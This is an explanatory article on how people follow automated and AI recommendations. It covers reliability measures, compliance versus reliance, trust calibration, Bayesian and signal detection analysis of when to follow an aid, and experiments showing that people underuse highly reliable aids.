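# How People Follow Automated Recommendations: Reliability, Compliance and Estimates of Trust

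## What do reliability, compliance, reliance and trust mean?

People often make decisions with the help of an automated system, or *aid*, that recommends an answer and is sometimes wrong. The aid may be a simple alarm, a program that marks possible tumours on an X-ray, or an AI model that gives advice in words. In each case, the person decides whether to follow the recommendation. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), psychology, economics and robotics have studied how people make this choice and how much it reveals about their trust in the aid.

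In airport security, a screener looks at an X-ray image of a cabin bag while a detection system checks the same image for explosives. If the system detects something suspicious, a red frame appears around that part of the image; otherwise nothing appears. The screener then clicks "OK", which lets the bag through, or "NOT OK", which sends it to a closer search. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, gave this task to professional screeners. They simulated the detection system and placed its right and wrong alarms themselves. Each screener judged 534 bags, 64 of which contained a bomb.

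### Four outcomes and one reliability figure

An aid that gives only yes-or-no answers can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. An alarm on a bag with a bomb is a *hit*, and silence on such a bag is a *miss*. An alarm on a bag without a bomb is a *false alarm*, and silence there is a *correct rejection*. The screeners' aid produced 48 hits, 16 misses, 32 false alarms and 438 correct rejections. *Reliability* is the share of an aid's recommendations that are correct over a stated set of cases. Silence counts as a recommendation to let the bag pass, so here

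reliability = (hits + correct rejections) / all cases = (48 + 438) / 534 ≈ 91%.

A screener who knew only this number would overestimate how often the red frames were right, since only 48 of the 80 were. Bags without bombs made up 88% of the set, so an aid that never raised an alarm would have scored 88%. The number also doesn't show how the remaining 9% divides between false alarms and misses. The table compares the real aid's mix of errors with those of two invented aids that also make 48 errors in total.

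| Aid | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Reliability | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, rarely alarms | 16 | 48 | 0 | 470 | 91% | 16 of 16 |
| Huegli and colleagues | 48 | 16 | 32 | 438 | 91% | 48 of 80 |
| Invented, alarms readily | 64 | 0 | 48 | 422 | 91% | 64 of 112 |

A screener who always followed the first aid in the table would let 48 bombs through, while one who always followed the last aid would let none through but would send 48 bags without a bomb to be searched. The final column gives one of each aid's *predictive values*, the probability that a particular recommendation is correct given what the aid indicated and how common bombs are.

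Researchers do not all mean the same thing by "reliability". Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) varied a screening aid on three measures of it: the plain share of correct answers, the predictive value of an alarm, and d′. The last comes from signal detection theory and expresses how well a detector separates the two kinds of case, however readily it alarms:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

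where the hit rate is the share of target cases that set off an alarm, the false alarm rate is the same share for the other cases, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Even d′ can hide the mixture of errors. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), built two aids with the same d′ of 1.93. Half of their images contained a target, which makes both aids right about 81% of the time. Per 100 images, however, one made about 15 false alarms and 4 misses, and the other about 4 false alarms and 15 misses.

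### Compliance and reliance

*Compliance* means choosing what the aid recommended in a given case, whether or not the recommendation was right. In some of the airport test images, the frame surrounded something harmless while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the bag. A screener who rejected such a bag because of the weapon had not followed the frame, so Huegli and colleagues counted a rejection as compliance only if the screener had also marked the alarm.

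Research on alarms uses the word more narrowly. Joachim Meyer raised the possibility of two distinct responses to warnings in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). In Meyer's pair, compliance is acting when there is an alarm, and reliance is staying passive when there is none. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, computed the two as separate proportions:

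alarm compliance = "not OK" responses to bags with an alarm / all bags with an alarm

reliance in Meyer's sense = "OK" responses to bags without an alarm / all bags without an alarm

In principle, these behaviours should respond to different errors. False alarms give people reason to doubt the next alarm, and misses give them reason to doubt the next silence. Wiczorek and colleagues tested this with 60 students who searched blurred images for the digit 3. Before each image, a red cue meant "threat" and a green cue meant "no threat". The students responded to red cues in about the same way whether 75% or 95% of green cues were correct, as the theory predicts. But their response to green cues depended on how accurate the red cues were. They used the green cues when 95% of red cues were correct, but not when only 75% were. This suggests that the two behaviours are distinct but not independent.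 The evidence is weaker for the first finding, because a study with only about 15 students in each condition could have missed an effect on responses to red cues.

Studies of AI advice use "reliance" more broadly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 of these experiments and describes reliance as the observable behaviour of accepting or rejecting AI advice. Much of the difference comes from the kind of aid. An AI adviser that names a diagnosis or picks one of two options makes an explicit recommendation every time, so there is no silence during which a person could stay passive, and Meyer's distinction doesn't apply. In the broad sense, reliance is the general pattern of letting an aid's output settle one's decisions, and compliance is doing so in a single case.

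### Trust

The most common definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or a person. Other writers had defined trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability, which is an intention, or as the act of putting oneself at risk, which is a behaviour. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, drawing on the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, for whom beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. If trust were defined as behaviour, an operator who trusts an automatic controller and intends to use it, but lacks the time to switch it on, would count as distrustful.

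The attitude of trust, the observed behaviour and the person's *reliability estimate* (the belief about how often the aid is right) therefore need separate names. Suppose a screener has learned that about six red frames in ten are correct, and feels uneasy about depending on such a system. The screener may still send every framed bag to a search, because a missed bomb is so much worse than a wasted search. Compliance is then 100%, even though the reliability estimate is modest and trust is low.

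Chavaillaz and colleagues found a gap of this kind between attitude and behaviour. Certified screeners acted on 76% of the aid's alarms and students on 58%. When the aid indicated no target, the screeners passed 96% of the bags and the students 88%. Yet the two groups' average trust ratings, 4.3 and 4.0 on a seven-point scale, did not differ significantly. The behavioural comparison included 12 screeners and 15 students, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in trust. In a larger sample of 59 screeners, however, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, also found no significant correlation between trust ratings and either compliance or reliance in Meyer's sense. The ratings are also hard to interpret, because both studies used a 12-item questionnaire that includes the statement "The system is reliable",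 and agreement with that statement looks more like a reliability estimate than an attitude.

Because the link is so loose, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, favour using compliance and reliance as behavioural terms that imply no psychological cause. Trust still matters to designers, who want it to match what the aid can do. Lee and See call this match *calibration*. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the aid's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them.

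### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the terms *misuse* and *disuse* for following an aid too much or too little. They defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and they named false alarms as a common cause. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

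These terms describe how a person treats a machine over a stretch of work. Studies of AI advice apply the same idea to single decisions. *Over-reliance* is accepting a wrong recommendation, and *under-reliance* is rejecting a correct one. The same group can make both errors with the same aid. In the 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, screeners looked for bombs inside laptops and other electrical devices. When these devices lay in separate trays, screeners dismissed 42% of the aid's correct alarms and passed 60% of the bombs it had missed. When the devices stayed inside the bags, they dismissed 54% and passed 82%.

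The aid may not have caused all the errors of the second kind. The bombs were hard to see, and a screener might have missed many of them with no aid. To measure the effect of the recommendation, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided without it.

### The standard experiment

The usual solution is to ask people for a judgement before showing them the recommendation. Of the 22 AI-advice studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did this.

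In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing about famous people, a task meant to make the later memory test harder. In each of the 40 trials that followed, a participant saw two pictures, chose the one they thought they had seen before, and rated their confidence. A line of text then showed an image recognition algorithm's suggestion, left or right. The participant made a final choice, learned whether it was correct, and marked their trust in the algorithm on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The algorithm was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant's group.

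The first choice, the recommendation and the final choice can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. The last column shows how Raees and Papangelis label them under what they call the traditional view.

| First choice | Recommendation | Final choice | Traditional label |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance |
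| wrong | right | right | appropriate |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance |
| right | right | right | appropriate |

The top row shows a weakness in this scoring. The participant ends up with the aid's wrong answer but had chosen it before seeing any advice. A newer approach, used in 10 of the 22 studies, counts only the four patterns in which the first choice and the recommendation disagree. The *switch rate* is the share of these initial disagreements in which the person adopts the recommendation.

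Asking for a first judgement has a price in realism. The red frame in the airport studies appeared together with the X-ray image, and screeners did not record a verdict beforehand. Wiczorek and colleagues kept their task to a single judgement per image and found a baseline another way, by mixing blocks of trials with cues and blocks without. They described each student's readiness to report a target by a threshold,

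c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)],

in which the two rates are now the student's own, and a lower c means a greater readiness to report a target. Compliance is then c without cues minus c after a red cue. A value of zero means that the red cue made no difference to the student's readiness. This method yields an average over many trials, whereas a recorded first choice shows what happened in each one.

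Feedback and repeated trust ratings are less essential. Huegli and colleagues (2025) gave feedback only during 66 practice trials and asked about trust once, at the end. Yang and colleagues gave participants feedback on their final choice, and because there were only two options, participants could also work out whether the aid had been right. Participants rated their trust after every trial, which gave 39 measured changes in trust per person. Yang and colleagues did not ask participants how often they thought the aid was right, so a researcher who wants this estimate of reliability has to add the question.

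## When should a person follow a recommendation?

Someone who knows an aid's hit rate and false alarm rate can work out how likely a particular recommendation is to be correct. Whether to follow it then depends on what else the person knows about the case and how much harm each kind of error would do. People often depart from this calculation, but researchers need it as a standard for judging whether someone relies on an aid too much or too little.

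### Bayes' rule and predictive value

Take an aid with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate, and a screener who has not yet looked at the bag. All the screener knows at first is the *base rate*, the share of bags that contain a bomb. This is the *prior* probability of a bomb. Bayes' rule gives the *posterior* probability, the one that applies once the alarm has sounded:

P(bomb | alarm) = P(alarm | bomb) × P(bomb) / P(alarm)

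The vertical bar means "given". The same rule gives P(no bomb | alarm), with the same denominator. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(alarm) and leaves a simpler rule about *odds*, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

P(bomb | alarm) / P(no bomb | alarm) = [P(bomb) / P(no bomb)] × [P(alarm | bomb) / P(alarm | no bomb)]

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

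The *likelihood ratio* of an alarm is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, which here is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. For silence it is the miss rate divided by the correct rejection rate, 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of a bomb by nine, and silence divides them by nine.

If half of all bags contain a bomb, the prior odds are 1 and the odds after an alarm are 9, a probability of 90%. If only 5% contain a bomb, the prior odds are 1/19 and the odds after an alarm are 9/19, a probability of 9/28, or about 32%. Counting bags gives the same result. Of 1,000 bags, 50 contain bombs and set off 45 alarms, while the other 950 set off 95, so 45 of the 140 alarms are correct.

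| Base rate | Alarms that are correct | Silences that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% | 97% |
| 5% | 32% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 8% | 99.9% |

The aid's reliability is 90% in every row because it is right about 90% of the bags with bombs and 90% of the bags without them. Its predictive values still change greatly, so a predictive value from a test with many targets does not apply to a workplace where targets are rare. An alarm from Huegli and colleagues' airport aid has a likelihood ratio of 11. In their test, 60% of the aid's alarms were correct, but only about 0.1% would be correct if one bag in 10,000 contained a bomb.

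### Adding the person's own evidence

The screener also looks at the X-ray image, and what the screener sees has a likelihood ratio of its own: how much more probable that sight would be if the bag contained a bomb. If the screener and the aid err independently given the truth, the two ratios multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of own evidence × likelihood ratio of recommendation

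Two weak indications can add up to a strong one if they are independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A physician and an AI system each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who do not, so a flag from either has a likelihood ratio of 70. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%.

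Independence "given the truth" means that the AI is no more likely to flag a healthy patient if the physician also flags that patient, and no more likely to miss a sick patient if the physician also misses them. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, use this assumption as an idealised baseline for cases where neither the person nor the AI has access to the other's output, and they acknowledge that it may fail in many real deployments. Keeping the two judgements separate does not guarantee independence, because the same harmless shadow on an X-ray can mislead both the physician and the AI.

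When errors are not independent, the likelihood ratio of the recommendation has to take account of what the person has already seen:

P(alarm | bomb, own evidence) / P(alarm | no bomb, own evidence)

An aid's published error rates do not supply these numbers. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) tested how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations about images. It notes that participants who received the AI's error rates could compute a Bayesian posterior from them only if they treated the recommendation as independent of what they had seen in the image.

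Shared false alarms can make a second flag much less informative. Suppose the AI in the disease example flags one in ten of the healthy patients whom the physician flags, instead of one in a hundred, while their hits remain independent. The AI's flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.1 = 7, and the probability of disease after both flags is only 33%. If the AI shares half of the physician's false alarms, the probability is 9%. If it reproduces the physician's judgement, its flag adds no information and the probability stays at 6.5%. In all of these cases the AI flags 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones, so testing the AI alone would not distinguish between them.

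A person who overlooks the correlation counts the shared evidence twice, which can make informative advice harmful. In a second model by Amin and colleagues, the person and the AI each average a set of equally informative cues. Suppose a physician has ten cues and the AI has four, three of which the physician already has, and neither has other information. The best estimate uses the 11 distinct cues, and its expected squared error is 9% lower than that of the physician's own estimate. A physician who treats the two averages as independent gives the three shared cues double weight, and the expected squared error is 2% higher than without the AI. Amin and colleagues use the term *overlap coefficient* for the share of the AI's cues that the person already has, which is three quarters in this example. Their formulas imply that this kind of harm can occur only when the overlap is above one half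 and the AI is weak compared with what the person already knows.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists mistakenly treated AI predictions and their own information as statistically independent, although they also gave the predictions too little weight.

Some direct measurements of the correlation between human and model errors come from forecasting. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's language models GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science survey experiments. They then combined the human and model forecasts using a cautious rule meant for a person who is unsure how good the model is. Compared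 with the best use of the human forecasts alone, this left the error on ForecastBench unchanged and reduced it by about 3% on the survey experiments. Prompting the model to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, respectively, and the error reduction on the survey experiments rose to about 6%.

The 0.96 figure probably overstates how much people and models think alike. ForecastBench asks yes-or-no questions, so human and model errors are both distances from the same outcome, 0 or 1. Two forecasters who both answer "60%" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, whatever their reasons. The survey experiments did not have yes-or-no outcomes, so their weaker correlation may be a better guide to shared mistakes.

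### Costs and the decision to act

A posterior probability of 32% does not yet settle whether to search the bag. Let p be the probability of a bomb, given everything the screener knows. Let C_FA be the cost of searching a harmless bag and C_M the cost of letting a bomb through, each measured against the correct decision for that bag. Searching then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, and letting the bag pass has an expected cost of p × C_M. The screener should search when

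p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_FA,

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the screener should ignore an alarm that is correct 32% of the time. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%. The screener should then search every bag that sets off the alarm, even though more than two thirds of the searches will find nothing. At a base rate of 1%, the same alarm is correct 8% of the time, which is just below the threshold, so the screener should let the bag pass.

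The same rule applies when the aid stays silent. At a base rate of 5%, the probability of a bomb is 32% after an alarm and 0.6% after silence. For a screener with no other evidence, the recommendation makes a difference only if the threshold lies between these two values, which happens when a miss is between about 2 and 171 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is less than about 2 times as bad, the best policy is to search no bags. If it is more than about 171 times as bad, the screener should search every bag, even when the aid is silent.

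The physician and evolutionary biologist Randolph Nesse has used this reasoning to explain why the body's defences so often seem excessive. In an example from *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018), running away from a noise uses 100 calories and prevents a lion attack that would use 10,000. Running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. (Someone who runs uses the 100 calories even if the lion is there, so staying when there is a lion loses 9,900 more calories than running, and the threshold is 100 / (100 + 9,900) = 1%.) Nesse concludes that 99% of such responses will be false alarms and still be normal. Strictly, the 99% figure applies to noises right at the threshold, and including noises that are much clearer signs of a lion would lower the overall share of false alarms.

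### Sensitivity and the cutoff

*Signal detection theory* adds a model of the person's own evidence. It assumes that the person summarizes everything they see in a case as one number, x, which is higher the more strongly the case suggests a target. Across cases with a target, and across cases without one, x follows a normal distribution with the same spread, but its average is higher when there is a target. The person's *sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. With d′ = 0 the person cannot tell the two kinds of case apart, and with d′ = 5 they almost never confuse them.

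Because the distributions overlap, the person needs a *cutoff* and reports a target whenever x is above it. A lower cutoff produces more hits and more false alarms. Sensitivity depends on eyesight, skill and image quality, whereas the person can choose the cutoff.

The best cutoff follows from the cost rule. Set the zero point of x halfway between the two averages, which then lie at −d′/2 and +d′/2. Dividing the height of one normal curve at x by the height of the other gives the likelihood ratio of the evidence:

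likelihood ratio of x = e^(d′x)

In terms of odds, the cost rule is to act when the posterior odds exceed C_FA / C_M. The posterior odds are the prior odds times e^(d′x). Taking logarithms and solving for x shows that the person should report a target when x is above

c* = ln(β*) / d′, where β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [C_FA / C_M]

and p is now the probability of a target before the person looks. With equal base rates and equal costs, β* = 1 and the best cutoff is zero, the midpoint.

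In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy derives an equivalent rule and points out the difficulty it creates for baggage screeners. The cutoff should be high because bombs are rare, but low because missing one could be a disaster. In the formula, (1 − p) / p is 19 at a base rate of 5%, so if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the two factors cancel and the best cutoff is again zero.

### A different cutoff after each recommendation

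Robinson and Sorkin extended this theory to people with aids in 1985. In their *contingent criterion model*, the aid judges first, and the person then applies one cutoff after an alarm and another after silence. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) describe this model as the most common account of how people use aids that give yes-or-no judgements.

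The best pair of cutoffs comes from a single substitution. The recommendation has already changed the probability of a target, so its predictive value takes the place of the base rate. With equal costs, and with + for an alarm and − for silence:

c₊ = ln(β₊) / d′, where β₊ = [1 − P(target | alarm)] / P(target | alarm)

c₋ = ln(β₋) / d′, where β₋ = [1 − P(target | silence)] / P(target | silence)

An alarm lowers the cutoff and silence raises it, so weaker evidence is enough for the person to report a target after an alarm. If the costs differ, both β₊ and β₋ are multiplied by C_FA / C_M, as before.

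*Online Supplement 1* to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), a study of how efficiently people use diagnostic aids, gives the resulting performance of the person and aid together:

team hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c₊) × H + Φ(d′/2 − c₋) × (1 − H)

team false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c₊) × F + Φ(−d′/2 − c₋) × (1 − F)

Here d′ is the person's sensitivity without the aid, H and F are the aid's hit rate and false alarm rate, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The first term of the team hit rate covers the targets that the aid detected, for which the person uses the lower cutoff. The second term covers the targets that the aid missed, for which the person uses the higher cutoff. Multiplying by H and 1 − H again assumes that the person and the aid err independently.

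Take a person with d′ = 2, the aid with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate, a base rate of 50% and equal costs. Alone, the person uses a cutoff of zero and is right in Φ(1) ≈ 84% of cases. Someone who always follows the aid is right 90% of the time. To do better, the person needs both cutoffs. After an alarm the probability of a target is 90%, so β₊ = 1/9 and c₊ = ln(1/9) / 2 ≈ −1.10. After silence, c₋ ≈ +1.10. Then

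team hit rate = Φ(2.10) × 0.9 + Φ(−0.10) × 0.1 ≈ 0.982 × 0.9 + 0.461 × 0.1 ≈ 93%.

The team false alarm rate is about 7%, so the person and aid together are right 93% of the time.

Bartlett and McCarley also describe simpler strategies. In one, the person effectively tosses a coin whenever they disagree with the aid. In another, called *probability matching*, the person defers to the aid in a share of cases equal to its reliability. The last row of the table covers an aid that reports the strength of its evidence instead of only yes or no. Two independent sources of this kind can reach a combined sensitivity of √(d′₁² + d′₂²).

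| Strategy (base rate 50%, equal costs) | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ignore the aid | 84% |
| Toss a coin when person and aid disagree | 87% |
| Probability matching | 89% |
| Always follow the aid | 90% |
| Best cutoff after each recommendation | 93% |
| Best use of an aid that reports strength of evidence | 95% |

Even a person who uses the best cutoffs will sometimes over-rely or under-rely on the aid. In 1,000 cases, this aid gives 100 wrong recommendations. The person rejects about 46 of them and accepts the other 54, and also rejects about 16 of the 900 correct ones. Changing the cutoffs to reduce one kind of error would increase the other kind by more, so the total number of errors would rise.

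The calculation also gives the best switch rate for experiments that ask for a first judgement. Working alone with a cutoff of zero, the person disagrees with the aid in about 227 of the 1,000 cases, and the aid is right in 143 of these. An aid that is right 90% of the time overall is right only 63% of the time when it contradicts this person, because the person's own judgement is also evidence. Even though the aid is more accurate than the person, the person does best to keep the first answer when the evidence for it was strong and to switch in the other disagreements. That means switching in about 165 of the 227 disagreements, a rate of 73%.

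When targets are rarer, always following the aid can be a poor strategy. If 5% of cases are targets, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the same person is right about 96% of the time without the aid and 97.5% of the time when using it with the best two cutoffs. Always following the aid is still right 90% of the time, but the person would be right 95% of the time by never reporting a target.

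### How much an aid can add

The gain from combining a person with an aid is often small. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, computed the highest combined sensitivity for many pairs of person and aid, letting both use their best cutoffs. A person and an aid who each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. At a base rate of 50%, this raises the share of correct decisions from 69% to 74%. If the aid's d′ is only 0.5, the combined figure is 1.08, barely better than the person alone. If the aid's d′ is 2, the combined figure is 2.06, and the person adds almost nothing to the aid. For yes-or-no aids, they found that a simple formula comes close to these maximum values:

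combined d′ ≈ √(d′_person² + d′_aid² − 0.3 × d′_person × d′_aid)

Meyer and Kuchar also examined what happens when a person gives the aid too much or too little weight. The ideal distance between ln(β₊) and ln(β₋) depends only on the aid's hit rate and false alarm rate, not on the base rate, the costs or the person's own ability. For the 90%/10% aid, it is 2 × ln(9), or about 4.4. They treated a larger distance as too much trust in the aid and a smaller one as too little. As trust becomes excessive, the combined performance approaches that of the aid alone. When there is too little trust, it approaches that of the person alone.

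Giving an aid the wrong weight matters more when the person and the aid differ more in ability. In the worked example they are fairly well matched, with d′ values of 2 for the person and about 2.6 for the aid. If the person moved the cutoffs half as far as ideal, or twice as far, they would still be right about 91% of the time, which is better than either could do alone. But an aid half as sensitive as the person offers little benefit at best, and a person who gives it too much weight does worse than with no aid. When the aid is three times as sensitive as the person, the problem is giving it too little weight, because every unwarranted override lowers performance below what the aid would have achieved alone.

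All these calculations assume that the person knows the aid's error rates, but people often have to learn them from experience. They also assume that the person's errors are independent of the aid's. Meyer and Kuchar think their figures are probably too high, because a person and an aid often work from the same information.

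## How does compliance change as an aid becomes more reliable?

People follow reliable aids more often than unreliable ones, but their compliance usually rises less than it should. They miss much of the benefit of a good aid, and they sometimes follow a poor aid that makes their decisions worse. How much they lose depends on the rule they use to combine the recommendation with their own judgement.

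### Candidate rules

The person with d′ = 2 from the earlier example is right in 84% of cases without help. Half of the cases are targets, misses and false alarms are equally bad, and the aid is as accurate on targets as on other cases. Besides the coin flip, probability matching and optimal cutoffs, this person might use either of two other rules. Under *better party*, they always follow the aid if it is more accurate than they are, and otherwise ignore it. Under *half-sized shifts*, they move their cutoffs in the right direction, but only half the ideal distance.

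Each rule implies a different relationship between the aid's reliability and the switch rate.

| Switch rate, by aid's reliability | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better party | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Probability matching | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Optimal cutoffs | 11% | 26% | 46% | 73% | 88% |
| Half-sized shifts | 6% | 14% | 26% | 46% | 64% |

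The rules also lead to different shares of correct decisions.

| Correct decisions, by aid's reliability | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better party | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Coin flip | 72.1% | 77.1% | 82.1% | 87.1% | 89.6% |
| Probability matching | 69.7% | 74.2% | 80.8% | 89.4% | 94.5% |
| Optimal cutoffs | 84.6% | 86.1% | 88.8% | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Half-sized shifts | 84.5% | 85.6% | 87.7% | 91.3% | 94.1% |

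Coin flipping and probability matching reduce accuracy when the aid is weak. With a 60%-reliable aid, they lower this person's accuracy from 84% to about 70%. Half-sized shifts still improve accuracy, because they move the cutoff part of the way towards the best one.

The switch rate alone is not enough to identify which rule someone uses. With a 90%-reliable aid, half-sized cutoff shifts and coin flipping lead to almost the same switch rate (46% and 50%) but different shares of correct decisions (91% and 87%). A person who shifts the cutoffs keeps their own answer when the evidence for it is strong, while a person who flips a coin gives up well-supported and poorly supported answers equally often.

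### Performance with a 93%-reliable aid

Bartlett and McCarley compared people's performance with seven such rules. Participants judged whether images made of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. Each pixel had a 52% chance of taking the dominant colour, so the difference was hard to see. Participants classified 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that had a d′ of 3. They read in the instructions that the aid was correct 93% of the time, and they learned after each image whether their answer was right.

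In the first and third experiments, the aid named a colour and displayed the strength of its evidence, for example "Orange 2.14". In the second, it named only the colour. The third experiment added a score, in which people gained five points for a correct answer and lost five for a wrong one. Each analysis included 36 people.

Four of the seven rules appear in the tables above: better party, coin flip, probability matching and optimal cutoffs. The fifth is to answer "orange" if either the person or the aid favours orange. The last two use the displayed strength of evidence. Optimal weighting, the best possible use of such an aid, gives more weight to the more sensitive party. Equal weighting reaches a combined d′ of (d′_person + d′_aid) / √2. For a person with a d′ of 2, optimal weighting gives a combined d′ of about 3.6 and equal weighting about 3.5, so participants could do very well without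 precise weights.

The next table shows how far each rule's predicted d′ lay above or below what participants achieved with the aid.

| Predicted minus observed d′ | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Equal weighting | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Optimal cutoffs | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| "Orange" if either favours it | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
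| Better party | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | −0.23 | −0.28 | −0.31 | −0.27 |

The aid raised participants' d′ by 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58 in the three experiments, and the share of images they classified correctly rose from about 84% to 90%. But they would have reached 93% by copying every recommendation. Participants knew how reliable the aid was, so ignorance of its error rate cannot explain the shortfall.

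Showing participants a number for the strength of the aid's evidence had no detectable benefit. They could simply have deferred to the aid when the number was high and trusted their own eyes when it was low, but Bartlett and McCarley suggest that they ignored the number to save effort. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) describes later experiments in which the aid expressed its evidence as confidence ratings, likelihood ratios or verbal descriptions. Performance remained highly inefficient with every format.

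Probability matching came closest to the observed sensitivity, but participants were probably not using it. Someone who follows the aid in 93% of disagreements behaves as if their cutoff moves a long way after each recommendation, and participants' cutoffs moved much less than that. When Bartlett and McCarley fitted a model with adjustable cutoffs, the average cutoff was −0.54 after an "orange" recommendation and +0.60 after a "blue" one. The best values were −1.19 and +1.19, so participants moved their cutoffs about half as far as they should have.

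A rival model fitted the data equally well. In it, each person defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, however strong their own evidence is. The model fitted only if these shares were spread evenly between 0% and 100% across participants. Bartlett and McCarley thought it unlikely that people would have no common tendency, so they preferred the model in which people shift their cutoffs too little. That model is also consistent with earlier findings that people shift too little when targets become more common or errors have worse consequences.

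Small shifts in the cutoff may not be the whole explanation. A person with a d′ of 2 and cutoffs of −0.54 and +0.60 should get about 92% of answers correct, slightly more than participants achieved. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues tested a combination of the two models in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (2023). Their participants classified cases from numerical readings, in an easier or a harder version of the task. In the best-fitting model, people choose at random on each trial between moving their cutoff and deciding whether to defer outright.

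Performance can be worse in more realistic tasks. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) describes three experiments in which people searched X-ray images for a knife, again with a 93%-reliable aid. Their performance was closest to the coin-flip rule, the least efficient of those compared. This held when the researchers changed the timing of the recommendation, how certain participants were about the target's appearance, and how common targets were. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) also found that performance was closest to the least efficient rules.

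The difficulty may arise partly because the aid is a machine. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reported that people working with an aid that had a d′ of 3 combined their own judgements with the aid's much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs.

### Why the shortfall grows

Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that people used aids less efficiently as the aids became more reliable. They gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved performance, but people came closest to the best performance possible with their aid when it was 60% reliable, and fell furthest short when it was 96% reliable.

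This does not mean that people are skilled at using weak aids, because a person who ignores a weak aid loses little accuracy. In the worked example, perfect use of a 60%-reliable aid raises the share of correct decisions from 84.1% to only 84.6%. When the aid is 95% reliable, ignoring it lowers that share by 12 percentage points compared with perfect use.

*Leaving money on the table* tested 127 participants with aids of different reliability on tasks of different difficulty. They fell furthest short of the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable, and also when the task was hardest. According to the paper, this happened because participants failed to depend more on the aid when it was more reliable or when the task was harder.

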